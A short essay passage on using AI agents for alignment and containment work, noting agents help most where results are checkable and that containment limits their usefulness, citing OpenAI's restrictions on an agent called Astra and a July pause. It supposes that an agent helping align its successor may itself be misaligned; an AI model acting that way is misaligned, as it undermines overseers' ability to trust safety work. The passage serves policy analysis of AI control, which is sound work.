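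Agents will probably speed up work most when its results can be checked. They can search for planted faults, try to break a spending limit, or run an audit on thousands of new scenarios. They help less when nobody can say whether the result is right, such as when a team decides whether its tests cover the kinds of misbehaviour that matter. OpenAI measured success in September only on tasks where it could establish the true outcome, so its figures are weak evidence about other tasks. Both alignment and containment include tasks of each kind. A laboratory that adds agents wherever they are most productive could therefore end up with many more tests and monitors but no better reason to believe they are the right ones.

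Using agents for safety research also links the two approaches, because an agent that helps to align its successor may itself be misaligned. A laboratory needs enough containment to use such agents safely, but containment makes it harder to get work from them, as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra showed. The pause in July resulted from not having enough containment earlier. When a laboratory weighs the price of a secure research environment against its benefits, it should count the alignment research the environment makes possible as well as the harm it prevents.
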